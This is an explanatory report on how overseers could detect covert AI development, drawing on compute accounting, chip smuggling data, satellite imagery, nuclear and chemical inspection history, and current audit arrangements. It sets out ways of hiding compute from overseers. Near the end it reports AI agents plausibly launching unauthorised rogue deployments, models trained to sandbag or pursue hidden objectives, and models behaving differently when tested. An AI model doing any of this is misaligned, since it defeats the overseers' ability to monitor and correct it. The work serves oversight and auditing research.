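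The company's leaders could still remove the reporting function or run the hidden project on a model that never had it, because they control the instructions, the training and the network connection. An outside overseer would have to confirm that the function was working on all the company's computing, including any it had not declared.

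## Signs in chips, power, money and staff

An overseer can also look for a covert programme without inside help. The work uses chips, electricity, money and skilled people, and whoever supplies them usually keeps records. United Nations inspectors used such records to expose part of a secret weapons programme in Iraq in the 1990s.

### Iraq's growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological weapons. Iraq said it had none and admitted only to some defensive research. The inspectors' best lead was growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. A germ-weapons plant needs far more of it than hospitals use to diagnose infections.

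Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988, nearly two centuries' supply for its hospitals, which used less than 200 kilograms a year. Much of it had arrived in large drums, which were an odd choice for hospitals because the powder spoils soon after the container is opened. The inspectors subtracted the medium they could find and the amount civilians could plausibly have used, which left about 17 tonnes unaccounted for. Iraqi officials said they had ordered too much by mistake and that rioters had destroyed the missing medium in 1991.

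On 1 July 1995, after months of questions about the growth medium, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials, unsure what he would tell the inspectors, then disclosed that they had filled bombs and missile warheads. They also handed over more than half a million pages of documents, which they said Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm.

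The inspectors added up the growth medium Iraq had ordered from abroad, subtracted the uses Iraq could explain, and investigated the rest. This revealed that Iraq had produced germs, but not what it had done with them. The method suited growth medium because foreign sellers had their own records of the orders and legitimate use was tiny.

An unexplained remainder in the accounts is a reason to ask questions, but treating it as proof can lead to false conclusions. Iraq destroyed weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so its accounts never balanced. In 2003 the American and British governments took the gaps as evidence of stocks that turned out not to exist.

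### Accounting for computing

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar method for AI, called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, outsiders check the register, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart had treaties between states in mind, but a regulator or a company's own board could use the same method.

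The overseer begins with an inventory of the chips. The company's own list isn't enough, since a company that hides a project may also hide the chips it runs on, so the overseer compares the list with the sellers' invoices and with the machines in the building. The next step is to estimate how much computing the chips could have done:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds.

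Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes to useful work. It is always well below 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for other chips.

A company with 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. The overseer subtracts the declared work (training runs, smaller experiments and answering customers' requests) and an allowance for repairs and idle time. If these account for 97 per cent of the total, the remaining 3 per cent is about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the training of GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the unexplained part would be enough for almost two training runs of that size.

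In practice, the overseer might not be able to detect a remainder of 3 per cent. Meta reported utilisation of between 38 and 43 per cent when it trained its Llama 3 model on H100s in 2024. For 100,000 chips over a year, the difference between those two figures is 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about four times the missing amount. Iraq's order for growth medium was some 200 times a year's civilian need, so the inspectors could have been wrong about hospitals' needs by a factor of ten and still seen the excess. An overseer of an AI company has to subtract one very large number from another, and an error of even a few per cent can hide the remainder.

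Counting chip-hours avoids some of this trouble, because a log can show which job occupied each chip at each hour without anyone estimating how efficiently it ran. The company has 876 million chip-hours in a year. An undeclared 3 per cent would be 26 million chip-hours, or 3,000 chips running all year.

A dishonest company would respond by padding the declared jobs. It could report a 30-day training run as taking 33 days and use the extra three for the secret project. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the overseer repeat parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, to check whether a job needed the time booked to it. This is hard to arrange, since few companies would let their code and data leave their premises. Baker and colleagues propose power meters and other sensors on the chips as a further check, but they list predicting a job's best possible utilisation and its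 power draw as an unsolved problem.

A company could also hide computation by training with less precise numbers than its overseer assumes. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less exact but often good enough. If the overseer assumed 16-bit training, a company using 8-bit numbers could do nearly twice as much computation as the overseer estimated. The overseer would have to look at the code, or at least at measurements from the chips, to notice.

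Faults often create innocent gaps between the chip time a developer has available and the time it can account for. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, although useful training filled more than 90 per cent of the time. Engineers also rerun failed experiments and forget to switch off machines. A regulator that opened an investigation at every 3 per cent gap would probably be investigating every large developer. A better sign of a secret programme would be a gap that recurs at the same hours or on the same chips, or one that closes as soon as somebody asks about it.

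### Work too small to count

Even perfect accounts would not reveal most research. Barnett (2025) estimates that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed above, the 10²¹ FLOP used for such an innovation would take about 700 chip-hours, less than a millionth of the 876 million that the company in the example has in a year. About two-thirds of the innovations needed fewer than 16 H100-equivalents, so a somewhat more sensitive method would not help much. Scher calls a cluster of eight chips "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

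Barnett counted only the computing used to develop an idea, and an idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large model. Scher cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google as saying that many ideas fail this way. He also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at large and small scale. A secret project that wants to build a leading model therefore has to run bigger tests at some point, and those are easier for an overseer to find.

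A secret project that wants a weapon may never reach that point. The company already has a leading model, and a team could fine-tune a copy of it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP for each parameter of the model and each token, or fragment of a word, in the training material. Suppose that the model has 100 billion parameters and the team has collected 100 million tokens, the equivalent of perhaps 10,000 scientific papers. The calculation is

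6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

where 10¹¹ is the number of parameters and 10⁸ the number of tokens. Eight H100s would finish in a little over five hours. The same team might need even less computing to remove the model's refusals, since it would be changing the model's behaviour rather than teaching it a new subject.

Compute accounting can therefore catch somebody training a large model from scratch or giving an existing one very long further training. It might also catch a programme that taught a model to hack through hundreds of thousands of attempted break-ins, since that could use a noticeable amount of chip time. For ordinary fine-tuning, the overseer would do better to check who copied the model's weights, where the copies went, and what material the team trained them on. Scher's catalogue includes logs of training data and a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code. The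 company could not secretly rewrite this ledger once an investigation had begun.

### Signs inside a known company

A secret team inside an AI developer works in a known building on chips the company bought openly, so satellites and customs records reveal nothing about it. The useful evidence is in the company's job scheduler, budget and staff list, which are much less trustworthy if the leaders are hiding the work.

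The clearest sign is a computing job without a matching result. A month of training on 20,000 chips should produce a model, or at least a record of why the run failed. If the log shows neither, someone may have recorded one project's computing time under another project. Scher similarly suggests checking a company's records against its products, because outsiders can see what it has released.

Spending is a weaker sign of a secret team than of a new site. The company has already paid for its chips, so the team costs little extra, and other teams wait longer to use them. The expenses worth examining are those the declared projects don't need, such as chips rented from an outside cloud provider, a specialist dataset, or a contract with a biology laboratory. Scher proposes that governments use financial intelligence to find chip rentals and hiring at organisations they already suspect. A bank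 or cloud provider would hold its own records, which the company's leaders could not edit.

An overseer can compare the payroll with the list of people assigned to declared projects, and ask what everyone else does. Managers can assign someone to a false project on paper, but the overseer can then check for evidence of the work. Someone who has supposedly spent a year improving a search tool, for example, should have written some code for it. Hiring specialists is a more ambiguous sign. A developer that hires virologists may be building a weapons tool, but it is far more likely to be testing its models for dangerous knowledge, as regulators want it to.

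The last sign is a model that is much better at something than its declared training can explain. Some of the work behind it may be missing from the declaration. For instance, a company might say it had removed virology papers from the training material, then release a model that plans virology experiments well. The company may have filtered badly, or a team may have added something afterwards. Scher proposes testing for unexplained gains to check compliance with a treaty that has halted progress, under which any large improvement would be suspicious. Such tests are much less informative while companies are free to improve their models and do so every few months.

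He gives other reasons to treat the results only as a prompt for further investigation. Researchers cannot yet predict well what abilities a given amount of computing and data will produce, so they have no firm baseline for calling a gain unexplained. Some models also detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Most importantly, the overseer cannot test a dangerous version that a team keeps to itself, and the company's public models may show no trace of it.

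Training methods can reveal a secret project even when test scores do not. Scher expects that researchers with only a small secret cluster would be tempted to try their best ideas on large monitored ones. An overseer who reviewed the code of every large declared run could look for new techniques. A new technique might be the result of ordinary research, but the company should then be able to show the experiments that led to it. If it can't, those experiments were presumably done elsewhere.

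### Signs of a hidden site

A state or company can evade monitoring of its declared chips by building a separate site, but it still has to acquire chips, power and a building. Baker and colleagues treat finding such sites as a separate task from accounting for known data centres. An overseer must do both, because even a perfect account of one site gives no information about another. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that large-scale computing is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it needs much more physical equipment. The computing used to train leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, which has made the largest projects more conspicuous.

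A larger hidden site would be easier to notice. The table assumes that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, runs at 40 per cent utilisation and needs 1.3 kilowatts, including power for the rest of the server and the cooling. The prices are based on Epoch AI's estimate that an H100 provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP a second per dollar, or roughly $45,000 a chip.

| H100s | FLOP in a year | Power | Purchase price |
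|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 10 kW | $360,000 |
| 1,700 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (one GPT-4) | 2.2 MW | $77 million |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 13 MW | $450 million |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 130 MW | $4.5 billion |
| 500,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁷ | 650 MW | $22.5 billion |

Sales records are the closest equivalent to Iraq's import orders. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, so a large share of them passes through a few companies before reaching a buyer. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards and relying less on finding secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train a single model across several sites. A project could then divide its chips among buildings that hold perhaps 5,000 each and are not very noticeable.

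Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers chips smuggled to China in breach of American export controls, shows the strengths and weaknesses of this tracking today. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The inspectors used the same method on Iraq's growth medium, comparing what was imported with what could be accounted for. The 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count, mostly newer models, have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, more than the entire company in the worked example has. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

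In a case against employees of Supermicro, a server maker, American prosecutors allege that one buyer ordered more servers than it could store or use, and that middlemen sent most of them on to China. An overseer could check any large buyer for the same mismatch by comparing its purchases with its floor space and power supply.

Checks by the seller can also fail. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch still counts the 2,400 chips in the order as smuggled.

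Public allegations of smuggling account for almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that the true number was 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch assumed a share between 10 and 80 per cent, with a middle value of 25, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Most of the buyers probably wanted the chips for ordinary commercial AI. The figures are still a reason to be cautious about sales records, which did not show where hundreds of thousands of chips had gone even though the American government was trying to stop the trade.

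Power use is harder to disguise than a purchase, but only at large scale. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts, and a grid operator will know about a customer of that size. But the operator may work for the state that is hiding the site, or the site may not use the grid at all. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a hypothetical covert Chinese programme beneath a hydroelectric dam that supplies its power. At smaller scale, the 1,700 chips that could repeat GPT-4's training in a year need only about 2 megawatts, which plenty of factories use.

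Satellite images can confirm what is happening at a site somebody already suspects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst looks for: a very large building with a flat, pale roof, electrical substations, rows of backup generators, and banks of cooling fans. In April 2025, a developer announced that the steel structures of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seems to have been nearing completion only around August.

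In spring 2025, aerial photographs also revealed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, although the company had permits for 15. xAI began to remove the extra turbines after residents complained.

Both sites were already public knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists thinks images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and warns that small and medium-sized ones may sit inside existing buildings without any of the usual features. In hot countries, even the substation may be indoors. Images also give only a rough idea of a site's capacity. Epoch counted cooling equipment to estimate Colossus's power and got a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that range is equivalent to about 150,000 to 385,000 H100s.

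A secret programme may also be noticed when skilled researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that the researchers were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to leading AI research, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice if a group of well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town. But AI companies already keep much of their research to themselves, so a halt in publishing is weaker evidence of a secret programme than it was in 1942.

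Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in checking a ban on AI research, and thinks traditional intelligence work and whistleblowers are the best ways to find covert projects. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that intelligence agencies develop technical ways to monitor AI computing without relying on another state's cooperation.

### How many chips could stay hidden?

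Scher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape a treaty under which governments tried to find and monitor every AI chip, though he has not modelled this. He assumes that inspectors would locate the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. The rest would be chips that a state hid before the treaty began, or gaming processors that someone had bought in large numbers and adapted. He expects the hidden stock to shrink over time as chips wear out.

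*AI 2040* gives a more detailed estimate of a narrower quantity, the share of the world's AI computing that China could divert if it began a competent effort one year before a deal with the United States, and the United States also did its part competently. The estimate, with 80 per cent confidence, is between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent at the start of the deal. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, puts the share of chips that would go unfound at 1.5 per cent, close to the top of that range. It says the two countries would find the other 98.5 per cent, partly because large sites are hard to hide and partly through the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC.

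The two estimates overlap almost completely as shares of the world's chips, though they differ widely in the number of chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 0.1 to 1.4 per cent would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. Even the bottom of that range is 20 times Scher's lowest figure. Much of the difference arises because the scenario is set later, when there are more chips. Epoch describes its 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents as about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a stock of some 22 million. Scher's range is 0.05 to 2.3 per cent of that. The overlap is mildly reassuring, although neither estimate has been tested against a real treaty and the people who made them share many assumptions.

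Both may be too low, judging by the smuggling figures. On Epoch's middle estimate, 3 per cent of the world's computing had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the *AI 2040* range. The comparison is imperfect, because *AI 2040* counts only what China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, and much of the smuggling has been exposed in indictments and newspaper stories. *AI 2040* also assumes much stricter enforcement than exists now. Even so, a state that had spent several years buying chips through middlemen before a treaty could start with a larger hidden stock than one that began a year ahead.

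How much a hidden stock of chips matters depends on what its owner wants to build. *AI 2040* calculates that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. In one branch of its scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while declared AI research uses around 100 million, some 200 times as many. This argument concerns a race to build the most powerful AI, and it offers little reassurance about a weapons tool, which does not have to be the best. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in about two months, and 500,000 could do it in little more than a day.

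## Testing a suspicion by inspection and audit

A tip from an employee or a gap in the chip records gives an overseer reason to look closer, but many such leads have innocent causes. Before accusing anyone, the overseer has to work out how likely it is that a single lead points to a secret programme.

### False alarms

Suppose that 2 per cent of AI developers run a covert programme, and that an audit catches 80 per cent of those programmes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest developers. Out of 1,000 developers, 20 would have a programme, and the audit would flag 16 of them. It would also flag 49 of the 980 honest ones. Of the 65 flagged developers, 16 would have a programme, so a developer flagged once has about a 25 per cent chance of having one.

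A second, independent audit of the same quality would flag about 13 of the 16 developers that have a programme and two or three of the 49 that don't. The probability after both alarms is about 84 per cent. Multiplying odds gives the same answer. An alarm is 16 times as likely at a guilty developer as at an honest one (80 per cent against 5), so each alarm multiplies the odds by 16:

1:49 → 16:49 → 256:49.

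Waiting for the second alarm would let about seven of the 20 guilty developers escape, because two such audits both catch a programme only 64 per cent of the time.

The 84 per cent also depends on the two audits erring independently. If both read the same job log, and an engineer has mislabelled a harmless project in it, both will flag the project. Suppose that, after a first alarm, an honest developer has a 50 per cent chance of setting off the second and a guilty one has a 90 per cent chance. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.8, and the probability of guilt rises from 25 to 37 per cent. If the second audit simply repeats the first, the probability stays at 25 per cent. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, recommend combining verification tools because every one of them is imperfect, but a combination helps only if the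 tools go wrong for different reasons.

Nobody has measured the starting figure of 2 per cent, and there are too few leading developers to measure it. It still has a large effect on the result. If a detailed report from an insider had already raised the probability to 30 per cent, one alarm from an independent audit would raise it to 87 per cent. An alarm in a routine audit of a company that nobody suspects justifies little more than a further check.

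### The order of work

Suppose an engineer tells a regulator that a team has trained a copy of the company's main model on virology data and left it out of the company's report. The regulator's first job is to preserve the job logs, messages, training data and every stored copy of the model. Companies often delete logs automatically after a few weeks or months, and anyone with the right permissions can delete a model in seconds. In the United States, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

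Anyone who receives an order to preserve records learns that somebody is investigating. The regulator can start with a cloud provider or another outside party that holds records, and later send the company an order broad enough not to single out one engineer. Few people should know about the inquiry at this stage, to protect the source and to spare the company a public accusation that may prove false. The regulator can tell the company's senior lawyers only if the company's leaders are not suspects.

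The regulator needs its legal authority ready before the company learns of the suspicion. Depending on the overseer, that authority may come from a statute, a search warrant, a contract or a treaty. Scher suggests that an international judge accepted by the host country could issue warrants for AI sites, so that a government could not simply shield its own companies.

Investigators should then interview people separately and soon, before they can agree on a common account. They learn most from questions whose answers they can check against other records, such as who asked for the virology data and where the results went. Interviewees need to be able to bring their own lawyer, because an employee sitting beside the company's lawyer is unlikely to contradict the company. Baker and colleagues count interviews as a separate layer of verification that may expose inconsistencies, but their value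 depends on how well the people involved can lie. Scher notes that scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening, and would use them at most to prompt further questions.

Inspectors next compare those accounts with the logs, the payroll and the records of compute use. Specialists then examine the models and data to establish whether the stored copies match the declared ones, what the team trained them on, and what each version can do.

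The developer should then have a chance to explain. Its explanation is most useful if the investigators can test it. For example, if the developer says the work was an authorised safety test, the investigators can ask to see the approval and the results.

In the last step, investigators write a finding that states how confident they are in each part of the accusation. In this example, they might be highly confident that the team trained an undeclared model, moderately confident that the training made it more useful for weapons, and unsure whether the company's leaders knew. A single verdict of "violation" would hide those differences from whoever decides how to respond.

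### South Korea's laser experiment

In early 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a South Korean state laboratory, used lasers to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. They made 200 milligrams, enriched to 10 per cent on average and 77 per cent at most. This contained about 20 milligrams of that isotope, less than a millionth of what a bomb needs. South Korea still had to report it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations.

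Inspectors asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, before they knew of the experiment, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). South Korea refused both times. A stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, came into force in February 2004. Inspectors got into the centre in March but could not take samples, and officials kept insisting that the laser programme used no nuclear material. In August South Korea submitted its first declaration under the protocol and disclosed the experiment, which the government said it had discovered in June.

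The government blamed KAERI, saying that only the institute's president had authorised the work and that about 14 scientists had taken part. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* supports part of this account. KAERI told its own ministry nothing until late June 2004, apparently because it thought it could conceal such a small amount. The ministry therefore broke its reporting duty to the IAEA without knowing it. If that is right, KAERI's own government was among the overseers it deceived.

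A second investigation, already under way, had taken much longer. In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles containing plutonium in samples from shielded rooms at a research reactor in Seoul. The sampling method was fairly new for such rooms, so the agency treated the result with caution. It raised the matter with South Korea in 1999, but South Korea admitted nothing. Further samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and in March 2004 South Korea acknowledged that scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982. The second set of samples made a laboratory error much less likely, but it did less to rule out contamination from elsewhere, since particles carried into the rooms could have appeared in both sets.

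Once South Korea began to cooperate, inspectors could test its story. The enrichment levels it had declared matched their computer model of the laser equipment, and analysis of the plutonium ruled out any date later than 1982. Other checks exposed discrepancies. The reactor's records placed a bundle of fuel in the core at the end of May 1982, but scientists had already dissolved it by then. Uranium that had supposedly come from a disused coal mine turned out to be depleted, unlike the uranium in natural ore.

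Inspectors could not answer some questions because the evidence was gone. South Korea said it had made about 154 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s, and its records agreed with that figure. But it had dismantled the laboratories in 1994, so the IAEA could not confirm how much they had produced. No operating records survived from the plutonium experiment. The agency's November 2004 report separates these gaps from what inspectors had confirmed. It calls the failures to report "a matter of serious concern", but describes the quantities as insignificant and finds no sign that the experiments had continued. The Arms Control Association reported that the investigation continued until 2008, when the agency said its concerns were resolved.

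### Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had detected a huge underground site at Kumchang-ri, in North Korea. The agencies suspected it would hold a nuclear reactor or a plant for separating plutonium, either of which would have broken a 1994 agreement with the United States. North Korea denied this and demanded $300 million for access to the site.

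In March 1999 the United States and North Korea agreed on a visit to the site, and the United States promised help with growing potatoes. An American team went in May and found unfinished, empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that they held no reactor or plutonium plant and were badly suited to either. A second visit a year later found nothing new, and North Korea never convincingly explained what the tunnels were for.

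The original suspicion rested largely on extensive digging, a test with a high false-alarm rate because North Korea digs many tunnels for ordinary military purposes. North Korea's refusal to admit visitors made the suspicion look stronger. South Korea and North Korea both refused, but only South Korea was hiding what the visitors were looking for. A refusal is some evidence of guilt, but secretive governments and companies refuse for many reasons. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, and that a treaty can make refusal an offence in itself. Making it a separate offence lets an overseer punish the refusal without guessing the reason for it.

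The result at Kumchang-ri was convincing even though North Korea had nine months' warning, because the shape of a tunnel is hard to change in that time. An AI developer with the same warning could remove everything of interest. Finding one site empty also did not rule out secret nuclear work elsewhere in the country. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and in 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist an enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

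### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is designed to avoid such long negotiations. A member state can demand an inspection of any site, declared or not, on the territory of another member it suspects of breaking the treaty, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. The treaty organisation's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours.

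The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. It must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival, and let it inside within 108 hours. Up to five days may therefore pass between the notice and the team's entry to the site. In the meantime, the inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles leaving the site. Once inside, they normally have up to 84 hours.

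A procedure called managed access lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off its computers, and limit chemical analysis to showing whether banned substances are present. Logging off computers is a reasonable precaution in a chemical factory, but it would leave inspectors at an AI company with very little to inspect. An AI version would need another way to protect trade secrets, perhaps a program trusted by both sides that searches the records and reports only possible violations.

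As Scher points out, no state has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accuser would probably have to reveal some of its intelligence, and it could expect a demand to inspect its own factories in return. If the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would look foolish and the suspect would seem cleared, even if it was guilty. States can also ask each other for clarification first, which is less risky. In Syria, where there was plenty of evidence of chemical attacks, the treaty organisation relied on fact-finding missions instead.

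The right may still deter some violations, though nobody can measure how many. For AI, a better design would make short-notice visits routine, so that inspectors could visit without accusing anyone and nobody would be embarrassed if they found nothing. The visits would also have to begin much faster. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that an inspection regime provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model.

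### Who may look inside an AI developer

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce demands for documents, and if the documents are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request the source code or access through the model's ordinary interface. A company that refuses or gives misleading answers risks the same fines as for other breaches. But the AI Act's articles on these models allow the Commission to request information and access, not to enter a building unannounced.

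California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, did not require an independent audit. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it uses outside assessors, but it chooses them itself. The state's attorney general can sue over breaches and, under general California law, subpoena documents, so that office is a more promising investigator than any assessor the company has hired. Illinois's law on frontier models also gives outside auditors a role. Such auditors could find a covert programme only if they were free to look beyond the models the company had listed for them.

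At the federal level, the White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document, signed by six companies, with four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord names no official auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In early December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and would aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors are to judge whether a company's controls on its models work, but the published terms do not include a search for models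 that the company has not mentioned.

The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. It has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide).

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for weeks or months. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access similar to an employee's, so that they can watch training and talk to staff. Its first evaluator is Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against commercial ties like these.

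OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Depending on the task, the evaluators can see unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, and can question researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September.

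What the evaluators may publish is still in dispute. Both companies sought considerable control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts only confidential information and that evaluators can disclose major redactions. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, evaluators may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. They can also disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

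Such terms may be tolerable for a study of model behaviour, such as Apollo's assessment, but they would seriously handicap evaluators who learned of a hidden project from an employee, because the company could call the whole project confidential. The talks also included a proposal for company staff to observe the evaluators at work, which would discourage employees from mentioning such a project. The contracts should state explicitly that an evaluator may report suspected concealment to a regulator or to the board, whatever the rules on publication.

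METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had some of the widest access so far for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how staff used the models. A METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for several weeks to test the software that monitors AI agents. METR says it accepts no payment for risk assessments, although companies let it use their models for free.

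METR looked for "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run on a company's computers without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means and the motive to start a small one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The conclusion about large deployments depends on the company wanting to find them, so it gives little reassurance about a programme that the company's own leaders are hiding.

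### How much assurance an audit gives

Audits differ so much that "an outside auditor found no problem" conveys very little on its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the differences explicit.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can see | Likely readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its interface, and some internal documents | Already possible |
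| 2, moderate | Months or more | Some of the system's internals, sample logs, compute records, and staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine any decision | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, with unannounced visits by several independent teams | Perhaps late 2027 |

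The dates for the top two levels depended on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

At level 1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust, and Brundage and colleagues say that audits at this level cannot detect undisclosed systems, undisclosed training runs or deliberate concealment. Level 2 can expose sloppiness, or a company that reports only its favourable test results. Only levels 3 and 4 aim to catch a company that is actively lying, and level 4 is meant to give states enough confidence to rely on it in a treaty.

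The published terms of the current arrangements fall short of level 3. An embedded evaluator may see more of one part of a company than a level 2 auditor would, but a four-month project on questions agreed in advance gives the evaluator no authority to investigate beyond those questions. For the next year or so, an overseer who suspects deliberate concealment will have to rely mainly on legal powers and insiders. A company should not be able to present a passed level 1 audit as evidence that it has no hidden programme.

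### What audits of models have found

Investigators with access to a model can look for abilities that it does not normally display, or for an aim that its makers have not disclosed. Researchers practise on models with deliberately planted secrets. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

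Hidden abilities have proved harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues reported an exercise in which one team trained some models to perform below their real ability and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably. A little further training often brought out a model's hidden ability, but it also improved some honest models, so a jump in performance did not prove concealment.

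These exercises support giving auditors generous access, but they were easier than a real investigation because the auditors knew there was probably something to find. In an ordinary audit they do not know that, and they have to test for many dangers at once. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings in which the testers ran the model. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years while polluting more on the road.

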